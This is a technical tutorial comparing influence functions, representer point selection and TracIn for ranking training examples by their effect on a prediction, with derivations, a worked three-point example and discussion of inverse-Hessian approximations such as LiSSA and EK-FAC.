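# Ranking training examples without inverting the Hessian: representer points and TracIn compared with influence functions

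## The ranking task and the cost of the inverse Hessian

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. The task is usually to rank the training examples for a given prediction, from those that did most to make it right to those that did most to make it wrong. The best-known tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study outliers and which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied to neural networks. The influence function's formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every model parameter. For most networks, this matrix is too large to store or invert. Two later methods, representer point selection and TracIn, rank the training examples without it.

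One use of such a ranking is to explain a model's mistakes. Koh and Liang tested this on hospital records, using a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) to predict from 127 features whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

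Another use is finding wrong labels. A mislabelled example often pulls the model in a direction that few other examples do, so the model's loss on that example depends heavily on whether it was in the training set. Someone with time to check a few hundred labels can start with the examples where this dependence is strongest. For language models, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) also lists data curation, safety auditing and finding contaminated or poisoned data as uses.

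### Removing one example and training again

The test example is the one whose prediction we want to explain, whether or not it comes from a test set. The most direct way to measure how much that prediction depends on a given training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the training example, training the model again, and measuring how the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) changes on the test example. The removed example is called a proponent if the loss goes up, because it had been helping, and an opponent if the loss goes down.

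Ranking all n examples by leaving out one at a time and retraining takes n + 1 trainings, so the 55,000 images of handwritten digits in one of Koh and Liang's experiments would require 55,001. Training a neural network twice on the same data also produces different models, because the initial parameters and the order of examples are random, and the effect of one missing example can disappear in that noise. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the error requires four times as many.

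### From one upweighted example to the inverse Hessian

Influence functions replace the removal with a very small change in the example's weight, for which calculus gives the answer without any retraining.

The vector θ holds the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) is the loss on an example z. Training minimises the objective R(θ), which is the average loss over the n training examples plus any penalty on the size of the weights. The loss gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it describes how sharply R curves in each direction of parameter space.

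Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the trained model, and at ε = −1/n the example has dropped out of the average. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, which means that the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well. By the chain rule the first term contributes H · dθ/dε. The second contributes ∇L(z, θ(0)), plus a piece that still carries the factor ε and vanishes at ε = 0. Hence

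H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

Adding weight to z moves the parameters towards a lower loss on z, but this raises the loss on the rest of the training data, which limits how far they move. The parameters move less in directions where the objective curves more steeply, which is why influence functions use the inverse Hessian.

One more application of the chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example t:

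dL(t, θ(ε))/dε = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), with both gradients taken at the trained parameters.

Removing z means ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The factor 1/n is the same for every training example and has no effect on the ranking. Without it, what remains is the influence score:

influence score of z on t = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Training examples with positive scores are called proponents, and those with negative scores are called opponents. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they report the effect of adding weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign given above.

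### A model with three training points

A model with two weights and three training points is small enough to do all of this by hand. The prediction for a point x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The objective is half the squared error, averaged over the three points, plus 0.5 times the squared norm of the weights. Its minimum is at w = (1, 1).

For squared loss, a point's residual is its prediction minus its label, and its loss gradient is the residual times the features. The Hessian does not depend on the labels. The three points contribute diag(6, 2), a matrix with 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the penalty adds 1 to each diagonal entry, giving diag(7, 3).

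The test example is (2, 1) with label 4. The model predicts 3, so the residual is −1 and the test loss gradient is (−2, −1). Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 7 and the second by 3, which gives (−0.286, −0.333). The influence score of each training point is the dot product of that vector with the point's loss gradient. For A, the score is 3 × (−0.286) + 1 × (−0.333) = −1.19.

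| Point | Features | Label | Residual | Loss gradient | Influence score | Change in test loss after exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | −1.19 | −0.49 |
| B | (3, −1) | 4 | −2 | (−6, 2) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| C | (0, 2) | 5 | −3 | (0, −6) | 2.00 | 1.92 |

The last column comes from solving the problem again without the point, keeping the factor 1/3 in front of the remaining losses so that the penalty keeps the same weight relative to them. Both columns rank the points C, B, A, which fits the residuals. The model's prediction for the test example is too low. B and C have labels above their own predictions and raise the test prediction, while A lowers it.

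The two columns are close in size only by coincidence. The influence function predicts a change of one third of the score, that is −0.40, 0.35 and 0.67, and for B and C the true change is about three times as large. Point C shows why. The formula predicts that removing C lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.33, but the weight actually falls to −0.2, because removing C also reduces the curvature (the second diagonal entry drops from 3 to 5/3). The prediction for the test example then falls by 1.2, and over that distance the squared loss rises faster than its initial slope suggests. Neither error matters much when one example is removed from many thousands. With three points, the influence function predicts only the order well, and only for signed scores. By absolute size, the influence scores rank A above B, while exact removal ranks B above A.

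### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs a model that has converged to a minimum of its training objective and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang guarantee both by assuming that the objective is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which the three-point example satisfies. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition.

Practitioners rarely train a large network all the way to a minimum, since this takes a lot of computation and can lead to overfitting. The gradient of the objective is then not zero at the final parameters, so the equation that starts the derivation is false. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, which means the objective curves downwards in some directions. Even at a minimum, the Hessian may not have an inverse. In a linear model with squared loss, each example adds curvature in only one direction, so three examples cannot determine four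 weights. Without a penalty, the parameters could move in some direction without changing any training prediction, and there would be no unique solution for the parameters after removing an example. Networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data have many such directions.

The loss may also not be differentiable everywhere. A support vector machine's loss has a kink, for example, and Koh and Liang found that the scores considerably overestimated the effect of removing a training example. When they computed the scores from a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with the true changes was 0.95.

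Koh and Liang tested how much these violations matter. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, their predicted changes closely matched those from leave-one-out retraining. On a convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. The second result deserves some caution because the network had only 2,616 parameters and retraining ran for 30,000 steps from the finished model, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

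Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise an analysis by Bae and colleagues, who split the gap between influence scores and retraining from scratch into five sources. The three largest were the difference between adjusting a finished model and starting afresh, incomplete convergence, and the constant that users add to the Hessian to make it invertible. Bae and colleagues concluded that for a deep network the influence formula approximates the solution of a different problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. In that problem, the weight of one example changes and the model adapts under a penalty that keeps its parameters and its outputs on the training data near their current values. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept this reading and say that it may miss large reorganisations of a network during training.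 A high score is therefore good evidence about the current model, but weaker evidence about what a fresh training run would have produced.

### What the inverse costs

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples. A network with 240,000 parameters is tiny by present standards, but its Hessian has 5.76 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take up about 230 GB as 32-bit numbers, and the p³ term alone is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the memory by four and the p³ term by eight.

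Restricting the calculation to the final layer makes the Hessian much smaller. A last layer that takes 64 features and outputs scores for 10 classes has 640 weights, leaving aside constant terms, so its Hessian is 640 by 640 and needs about 1.6 MB. Compressing the gradients of the other layers can still leave a very large matrix. Li and colleagues consider a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Even after random projection cuts each gradient to a sixteenth of its length, the matrix for that layer takes more than 80 GB.

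The score requires only the product of H⁻¹ with the test loss gradient, the vector (−0.286, −0.333) in the three-point example, rather than H⁻¹ itself. That product is the same for every training example, so it needs to be calculated only once per test example. Each training example's score then takes one dot product.

### Ways round the inverse

The shortcut that requires the least computation is to compute influence scores for the last layer alone and treat the layers below it as fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the results "at best mixed". An example may have shaped the prediction mainly by changing how the network builds its features, and a last-layer calculation omits that effect.

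Koh and Liang kept all the parameters and approximated the product step by step. Their main tool was LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed for training convex models. It rests on a matrix version of the geometric series. To approximate H⁻¹v, start with r₀ = v and repeat

rⱼ = v + (I − αH) rⱼ₋₁,

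where I is the identity matrix and α is a number small enough for the series to converge. After many steps, α rⱼ is close to H⁻¹v. The recursion never forms H. It needs only the product of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation delivers for roughly the price of a gradient, and each step can estimate that product from one random training example or a small batch.

Convergence is slow in directions of low curvature. Take H = diag(7, 3) and α = 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.3 in the first coordinate and by 0.7 in the second, so after ten steps the error is less than 0.001 per cent of its initial size in the first and about 3 per cent in the second. These two curvatures are close, but in a deep network some directions are thousands of times flatter than others, and accurate results often take thousands of steps. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite running times of several hours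 for a single test example, and each test example needs its own run.

Damping handles a Hessian that has no inverse by adding a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry. This raises all the eigenvalues by λ and, if λ is large enough, makes them all positive. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network. The right value is hard to find because there is often no true ranking to tune against. If λ is too small, LiSSA can diverge, and if it is large, the scores move further from the effect of removing an example. When training includes an L2 penalty, one principled choice is to set λ equal to the strength of that penalty, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) does. The damped matrix is then the Hessian of the objective the model was trained on. The 1 that turns diag(6, 2) into diag(7, 3) has this role.

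For large models the most important shortcut is EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and therefore has no negative eigenvalues. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) had already introduced K-FAC, a way to break up such a matrix. K-FAC drops all interaction between layers, which leaves one block per layer. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the inputs to the layer and the derivatives of the loss at its outputs. If those vectors vary independently, the block is the Kronecker product of two small matrices (every entry of one multiplied by the whole of the other), and inverting the small matrices inverts the block. For the GPT-2 layer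 with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block would have 5.6 × 10¹² entries (about 22 terabytes), while the two factors together have about 10 million (40 MB).

Independence is a strong assumption. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) keeps the directions that the two factors define but remeasures the curvature along each direction from the gradients. This eigenvalue correction is the E in EK-FAC, and it requires one more pass over the data. Damping then adds λ to each measured value.

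Studies differ on whether the correction is worth the extra pass. Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, traced most of K-FAC's error in a classification task to its wrong eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with small language models, found that K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings (a rank correlation of at least 0.97, though on few queries) and left the correction out. These results do not really contradict each other, because the experiments differ in model, data and measure of success. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used EK-FAC to speed up the series that LiSSA sums, which can give a more exact result than EK-FAC alone.

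Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They fitted it once per model and reused it for every query. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers and embeddings as fixed. Software packages have since made the technique routine. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses one called kronfluence, which for GPT-2 covers the transformer's 48 linear layers but not the embeddings.

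So the inverse Hessian is now practical to approximate, even for large models. Computing the loss gradient of every training example takes more compute. Over a whole pretraining corpus, it takes as much as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues could not do it for each query. For some queries they first picked out 10,000 candidate sequences by word overlap, which misses influential text that shares few words with the query. For others they searched a larger, unfiltered sample and compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass. A method that drops the inverse but still compares gradients across all the parameters also needs a gradient for every training example it ranks.

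## Computing representer points

Representer point selection takes much less computation than comparing gradients across a whole network because it uses only the final linear layer. It needs one forward pass for each training example and no backpropagation through the layers below. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved the theorem behind the method in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. If the last layer minimises a training objective with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), its output on any example, before a function such as softmax turns it into a probability, is a sum of representer values, one for each training example. Sorting these values gives the ranking.

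### The theorem and its proof

Let fᵢ be the last-layer features of training example i, meaning the activations that enter the final linear layer. If the network has a single output, the last layer is a vector of weights w and the raw output on example i is w·fᵢ. Let eᵢ be the residual, the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to that output. The objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) + λ‖w‖², with λ > 0.

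The theorem holds at any stationary point, that is, wherever the gradient of the objective is zero. There,

w = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ, with αᵢ = −eᵢ / (2λn),

and the raw output on a test example t is

w·fₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ·fₜ).

The proof takes three steps. The loss on example i depends on w only through the output w·fᵢ, and the gradient of that output with respect to w is fᵢ, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is eᵢfᵢ. The gradient of the penalty is 2λw. At a stationary point the two parts cancel:

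(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢfᵢ + 2λw = 0.

Solving for w gives the first formula, and taking the dot product with fₜ gives the second.

The argument holds even if the objective is not convex and the stationary point is not a global minimum, and the layers below can be of any kind. Earlier representer theorems covered kernel methods, which predict from an example's similarity to the training examples, but not neural networks. The penalty is essential because without it the term 2λw disappears, and the equation no longer gives a formula for w.

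The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and they stay nonzero only because shrinking them further would worsen the errors on some training examples. An example with a residual of zero does not counter this pull, so its αᵢ is zero, and so is its representer value for every test example.

A classifier with several classes has one weight vector per class. The coefficient αᵢ then has one entry per class, and each class score is a separate sum over the training examples.

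### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

In the three-point example, the features are the inputs, and the model already minimises an objective with a penalty, so it doesn't need refitting. The penalty is 0.5 times the squared norm, so λ = 0.5 and 2λn = 3. Each coefficient is therefore minus one third of the corresponding residual.

| Point | Residual | Coefficient αᵢ | Feature product fᵢ·fₜ | Representer value |
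|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1/3 | 7 | −7/3 |
| B | −2 | 2/3 | 5 | 10/3 |
| C | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The three values add up to 3, which is the model's prediction, and they rank the points B, C, A. B ranks above C, even though C has the largest coefficient, because B's features are more similar to the test example's. The influence scores rank C above B because they also depend on the curvature.

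A point's share of the output differs from the effect of removing that point. If we remove B and refit the model the same way, the prediction falls by 0.76, far less than B's share of 3.33, because the residuals of the other two points change and their shares make up for part of B's.

Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. In a softmax classifier, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. So after a fit to the true labels, an example's coefficient is positive for its own class and negative for all the others. Many networks also set negative activations to zero before the last layer, so fᵢ·fₜ cannot be negative. In such a network, the excitatory examples for a class all have that class's label and the inhibitory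 ones all have other labels, so the sign of a value adds no information beyond the label, and only the order of the examples is informative.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), who introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that excitatory examples are proponents when the model classifies the test example correctly and opponents when it does not. This rule applies to the score of the predicted class, since raising that score on a misclassified example increases the loss, but raising the score of the true class always lowers the loss. In the three-point example, the relation also depends on the label. The prediction of 3 is below the label of 4, so B and C, which are excitatory, are also proponents. If the label were 2, the representer values would not change, but every influence score would change sign.

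The same paper's appendix gives the representer formula incorrectly, taking the derivative of the loss at the test example, whereas the theorem takes it at the training example. In the three-point example, where the test residual is −1, the appendix's version gives 7/3, 5/3 and 2/3. These add up to 14/3 instead of 3, and they rank A first, although A's label pulls the prediction down. The error is probably only in the write-up, because Garima and colleagues report using Yeh and colleagues' coefficients in their experiments.

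### The procedure

1. Run every training example through the network and store its last-layer features. If the layer has a bias (a constant it adds to the output), append a 1 to each feature vector, so that the bias becomes one more weight under the penalty. Otherwise the sum leaves it out.
2. Refit the last layer with the L2 penalty, starting from the existing weights and leaving the other layers alone. With fixed features and the usual losses, this is a convex problem. Yeh and colleagues recommend gradient descent with a line search, which looks for a good step length at each step, or L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients.
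3. Check that the gradient of the objective, taken over the whole training set, is very close to zero.
4. Compute the coefficients from the residuals of the refitted model, and check on a sample of examples that the sum reproduces the raw output.
5. For each test example, multiply every coefficient by fᵢ·fₜ and sort the results.

The third step matters because dividing by a small λ magnifies any gradient left after training. If a gradient g remains, the proof above gives w = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ + g/(2λ), so the sum differs from the output by g·fₜ/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, this error is 500 times g·fₜ. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent rarely brings the gradient close enough to zero, so the procedure ends with a solver that uses all the training data at every step. Garima and colleagues criticize the method for this and describe the line search as complex and memory-intensive.

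### Labels or outputs as targets

The targets for the refit in step 2 can be either the true labels or the network's own outputs. Yeh and colleagues used the true labels to look for mislabelled examples in a dataset. To explain a finished network, they used its own outputs, because a refit to the labels could produce a model that behaves differently, and the values would then explain the wrong model. For a softmax classifier, using the outputs means minimising the cross-entropy between the original and refitted probabilities, and the residual becomes the difference between them.

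Refitting to the model's outputs instead of the labels affects much more than how closely the refitted model follows the original, because the training labels then affect the calculation only through what the network learned from them. In the three-point example, the model's outputs on A, B and C are 4, 2 and 2. A refit to these targets with λ = 0.5 predicts 2.38 for the test example, since the penalty shrinks the weights a second time. With λ = 0.005 it predicts 2.99, almost the original 3. The representer values of A, B and C are then 2.33, 0.00 and 0.66, so A ranks first, followed by C and B, whereas A ranked last in the fit to the labels.

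Both sets of values are correct decompositions of (nearly) the same prediction. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) shows why this can happen. The coefficients are not unique if the matrix of all the products fᵢ·fⱼ is singular, and it always is when there are more training examples than features. In the three-point example, adding any number to A's coefficient and subtracting it from B's and C's leaves the weights at (1, 1). Tsai and colleagues by convention use the coefficients given by the derivative of the loss, but that derivative depends on the targets. So the check in step 4 can catch a poor fit or a bug, but it cannot show that a ranking is right. Someone who wants to know how the labels shaped a prediction should fit to the labels, though the refitted model may differ from the original.

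### Choosing the penalty

A small λ lets the refitted model come arbitrarily close to the original but can make convergence slow. With a large λ, refitting converges quickly, but to a model that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues tested λ = 0.001 on VGG-16, an image classification network, with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The whole procedure took less than a minute. When they turned the sums of representer values into probabilities, the correlation with the network's outputs was almost 1 on both training and test images. However, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, the correlation could be very high even if the sums were some way off for the uncertain cases in between.

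Close agreement in the outputs does not determine the ranking either. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner refitted a network for CIFAR-10 with penalties λ of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 and listed the top three training images for one test image each time. Three different images ranked first across the four settings. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one λ over another, so a user should compute the ranking for several values and distrust any part of it that changes.

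### Speed

The refit happens once per model. After that, each test example requires one forward pass, plus one dot product with each training example. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues compared the method's running time with that of Koh and Liang's influence functions, averaging over 50 test examples.

| Dataset | Representer points: refit, once | Representer points: per test example | Influence functions: per test example |
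|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.09 s | 0.10 s | 267 s |
| Animals with Attributes | 12.41 s | 0.19 s | 173 s |

For 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, these figures imply less than two minutes for representer points and about three days for influence functions.

Most of that gap comes from repeating the Hessian-vector products for each test example. The running time also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds on CIFAR-10. For the last layer alone, a user can invert the Hessian directly and keep the result. Garima and colleagues computed the inverse directly for a CIFAR-10 network. The fair comparison today is with last-layer influence functions, and representer points have a much smaller speed advantage over those.

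Yeh and colleagues also found a numerical problem with influence functions: for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the influence score of every training image was exactly zero. The score contains the gradient of the test loss, which is nearly zero when the network is correct and very confident. Representer values do not contain this gradient, so they still ranked the training images for those test images. An influence function can also explain the network's output instead of its loss, so this advantage does not come from avoiding the inverse Hessian.

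### The antelopes that the model took for deer

In the best-known use of representer points, Yeh and colleagues examined why an image network mistook antelopes for deer. They had fine-tuned the network on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, until it classified more than 90 per cent of the test images correctly. It misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images ranked near the top of the list of inhibitory examples for the antelope score. Each of the four showed antelopes with another, often larger animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labelled as that animal.

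Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to lower the antelope score when small antelopes appear beside something large. They suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image. The network made the same mistake on the training set, where it misclassified 8 of 863 antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

The images are mislabelled in a sense, and they would have been hard to find by looking at the network's weights. It is less clear whether they caused the mistakes. The lists explain why the antelope score was low, but explaining why the deer score was high would need a separate list. A better test would compare the 12 lists with those for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the same four images top those lists too, they cannot be what distinguishes the mistakes from the correct classifications.

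Sui and colleagues found that four CIFAR-10 test images with the same predicted class had the same top three training images, in the same order. The coefficient αᵢ is the same for every test example, and images of one class have similar features. A few training images with large residuals can therefore rank highest for every test image in the class, so the ranking explains the class more than the individual prediction.

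### What the values leave out

Representer values describe the model with the refitted last layer, so if refitting changed the model's behaviour, they don't explain the original model. Tsai and colleagues describe a variant that skips the refit and takes the residuals from the original network. The ranking then applies to the original model, but the values no longer add up to its output unless its last layer was already at a stationary point of a penalised objective.

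Like any last-layer calculation, the method also misses what the lower layers learned from an example. An image that helped the network learn to recognise antlers may have almost no residual by the end of training, which makes its representer value close to zero. Yeh and colleagues note that the theorem can also apply to a hidden layer, with that layer's activations in place of the network's output, but this explains an activation rather than the prediction. Garima and colleagues see no clear way to trace influence through the lower layers' parameters, because a stationary point is harder to reach there.

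Representer values explain the model's output rather than its loss, so they don't depend on the test label. To find which training examples made a prediction wrong, someone has to choose a class score and then work out whether raising it would have improved the prediction.

### RPS-LJE and the return of the inverse

In 2021 Sui and colleagues proposed a repair, RPS-LJE, that removes the refit and the choice of λ. It keeps the trained last-layer weights w and assumes that the gradient of the training loss is already close to zero there. One gradient step uphill leads to a nearby point w*. Expanding the gradient around w* gives

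0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢfᵢ + H(w − w*),

where the residuals eᵢ and the last-layer Hessian H belong to w*. Solving for w and taking the dot product with fₜ gives the output on the test example as another sum over the training examples, in which the share of example i is

(1/n) w*·fₜ − (1/n) eᵢ fᵢᵀH⁻¹fₜ.

This calculation therefore uses the inverse Hessian again, though only for the last layer. Sui and colleagues include it in the coefficient αᵢ and write the share as αᵢ times fᵢ·fₜ. In general, H⁻¹ can't be factored out this way, because it is a matrix that comes between the two feature vectors in the product.

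The first term of the share is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For a network with one output, the last-layer loss gradients are eₜfₜ and eᵢfᵢ, so the last-layer influence score is eₜeᵢ fₜᵀH⁻¹fᵢ. Apart from the small step from w to w*, the second term differs from this score only by a factor that all training examples share. RPS-LJE therefore gives the same order as last-layer influence functions when the prediction is too low, and the reverse order when it is too high. In the three-point example, with w* so close to w that the step makes no difference, the second term is one third of the influence score, so the order is again C, B, A.

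Experiments by Sui and colleagues fit this. They show the four strongest positive and four strongest negative training images for each of three CIFAR-10 test images. By a count of those lists, RPS-LJE and influence functions share 22 of the 24 images, while the original representer method and influence functions share one. RPS-LJE also gave different lists for different test images of the same class, and its lists for one test image stayed the same when the uphill step size varied between 0.0005 and 0.01.

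RPS-LJE is therefore better understood as a last-layer influence function for the output than as a way to avoid the inverse. Inverting the last layer's Hessian takes little computation because the matrix is small, but it brings back some of the difficulties of influence functions. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the last-layer weights. The cross-entropy of a softmax layer is not, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a layer needs damping, so the user still has to choose a damping constant. Sui and colleagues also warn that the method does not suit networks whose training was stopped early for regularisation, because the gradient is then not close to zero.

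### Other penalties and tree ensembles

The theorem depends on the L2 penalty because its gradient, 2λw, contains the weights themselves. Many models with more features than examples use an L1 penalty instead, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The derivative of this penalty contains only the sign of each weight. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, recover the weights by multiplying each coordinate by its absolute weight. The representer value becomes

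αᵢ Σⱼ |wⱼ| fᵢⱼ fₜⱼ, with αᵢ = −eᵢ / (λn),

where j runs over the features. Two examples now count as similar only if they agree on features that the model uses.

They tested this on logistic regressions with an L1 penalty by removing the 1 to 5 per cent of training examples with the most positive values and retraining. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 1.36 million features, the prediction score fell by 3.73 on average, compared with 2.58 when they chose the examples using influence functions and 2.47 using the ordinary L2 formula. The L2 formula's weak result is expected, because the theorem behind it does not hold for these models. Scoring all the training examples for one prediction took 61 milliseconds, compared with 2,678 for influence functions.

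The same paper covers the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours low-rank matrices and is common in recommender systems. With this penalty, a user's predicted rating of a film can be split among other users' ratings of that film or among the user's own ratings of other films. Both splits add up to the prediction, so here too the sum alone does not single out one explanation.

Tree ensembles such as random forests have no last layer and no gradient with respect to their inputs, so *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) builds substitute features from the trees. One version gives each example a vector with an entry for every leaf in the ensemble. The entry is the leaf's output value if the example ends up in that leaf and zero otherwise. If an example reaches a leaf with value 5 in the first of two trees and a leaf with value 3.8 in the second, its vector contains those two values and zeros elsewhere,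 and the entries add up to the ensemble's output of 8.8.

Brophy and Lowd then fit a second model to these vectors, either a kernel logistic regression or a support vector machine, using the ensemble's predicted labels (−1 or +1) as targets. A training example's contribution is the product of its coefficient in the second model, its predicted label, and the dot product of its vector with that of the test example. A support vector machine gives most training examples a coefficient of exactly zero, so the list of contributing examples is short. Since the second model only imitates the ensemble, Brophy and Lowd choose its settings by how well its outputs correlate with the ensemble's on a tenth of the training data. Because the targets are predicted labels, a wrong label in the training data can affect the ranking only if it changed what the trees learned.

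## Computing TracIn scores

Influence functions and representer points both start from a finished model and assume that the gradient of its training objective is zero. TracIn doesn't need this assumption because it works from the training run. Each time training uses an example, the parameters move, and the loss on the test example falls or rises. The example's score is the sum of those falls, with rises counted as negative. Garima and colleagues define the score exactly for training on one example at a time, then approximate it so that it needs only a few saved copies of the parameters.

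### The ideal score and its lemma

At step s, training uses one example zₛ and moves the parameters from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. The ideal score of a training example z on a test example t is

Σ [L(t, θₛ) − L(t, θₛ₊₁)], summed over the steps s that used z.

As with influence scores, a positive value marks a proponent and a negative value an opponent.

According to a lemma in the same paper, the ideal scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss over training. Each step uses exactly one example, so adding up the scores of all the examples counts the change in loss at each step once. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so everything cancels except the initial and final losses.

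In the three-point example, both weights start at zero, where the test loss is 8. Training visits each point once with a step size of 0.1. For simplicity, the updates omit the penalty.

| Order of visits | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Total fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.20 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 7.99 |
| C, B, A | −1.68 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.20 |

The scores add up to the fall in loss in both rows, but A is the strongest proponent in one and an opponent in the other. When A comes first, the model predicts 0 for it, below its label of 3, so A's update raises the predictions. When A comes last, the updates for C and B have already raised its prediction to 5, above its label, so A's update lowers the predictions.

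The ideal score therefore describes one particular training run, including the effects of chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two identical copies of an example will almost certainly get different scores, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, because they rarely land in the same batch. The definition is also hard to use because it requires choosing the test examples before training and measuring their loss after every step, and it covers only training on one example at a time.

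### From loss changes to gradient products

If a step is small, the gradient of the test loss predicts how much that loss will change:

L(t, θₛ₊₁) ≈ L(t, θₛ) + ∇L(t, θₛ)·(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ).

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by −ηₛ∇L(zₛ, θₛ), where ηₛ is the learning rate, or step size. Substituting this gives a fall in test loss of about ηₛ ∇L(t, θₛ)·∇L(zₛ, θₛ). The TracIn score adds up these products over the steps that used z:

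TracIn score of z on t = Σ ηₛ ∇L(t, θₛ)·∇L(z, θₛ).

A training example scores highly if its gradient points in a similar direction to the test example's, since a step that reduces the loss on one then reduces the loss on the other.

The approximation leaves out terms of order ηₛ². In the three-point example, it predicts that the first step on A will reduce the test loss by 8.4, which is more than the loss itself, 8. The actual reduction is 6.20. With a step size of 0.01, the predicted reduction is 0.84 and the actual reduction is 0.82.

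The same first-order approximation lets TracIn score individual examples in a minibatch. A step on a batch of b examples follows the average of their gradients, and the ideal definition doesn't specify how to divide the resulting change in loss among them. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an equal split would give the same credit to the examples that helped and the ones that hurt. The first-order change is a sum with one term per example, so each example is credited with its own term, (ηₛ/b) ∇L(t, θₛ)·∇L(z, θₛ). If the batch size is constant, the factor 1/b doesn't affect the ranking.

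Garima and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the steps were small enough, but it doesn't test how the effect of a batch is divided among its examples. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions were the right size, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

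Any penalty on the weights also moves the parameters. The ideal score for the example used in a step includes the effect of this movement, but the first-order formula omits it. With strong weight decay, the TracIn scores may therefore not add up to the fall in loss, even if every step is tiny.

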